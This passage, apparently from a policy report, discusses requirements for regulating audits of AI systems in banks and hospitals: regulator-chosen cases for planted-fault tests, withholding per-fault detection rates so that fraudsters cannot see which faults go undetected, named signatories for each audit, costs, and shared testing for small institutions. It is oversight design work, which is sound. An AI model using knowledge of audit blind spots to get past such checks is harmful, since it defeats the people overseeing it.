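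Suppliers would have an incentive to test on easy cases, so published rates are comparable only if the regulator chooses the cases. Publishing results for each type of fault could also show fraudsters which faults go undetected, so the regulator could publish only the overall rates.

Finally, a regulator could require each audit to be signed by a named person who can withhold the opinion, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. Article 12 of the AI Act provides a narrow precedent by requiring the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified the results.

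The direct costs are the signatory's time and, if they are legally liable, insurance. Having a person sign each audit is much cheaper than having one approve every decision, but the signature may become a formality. The signatory could also take the blame for errors that nobody could have found from the available evidence. To make a real judgement, they need the lineage of both systems, the results of the planted-fault test and enough time to open some of the files. Professional standards for this work are only starting to appear. A British consortium that began work in June 2026 plans a voluntary code of ethics for people who audit and test AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

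All four requirements would burden small banks and hospitals most. Many of them buy the same products, so a regulator could test each common pair of systems once and share the results. Each bank or hospital would then need to test only what it had changed, such as its own instructions, data and thresholds.
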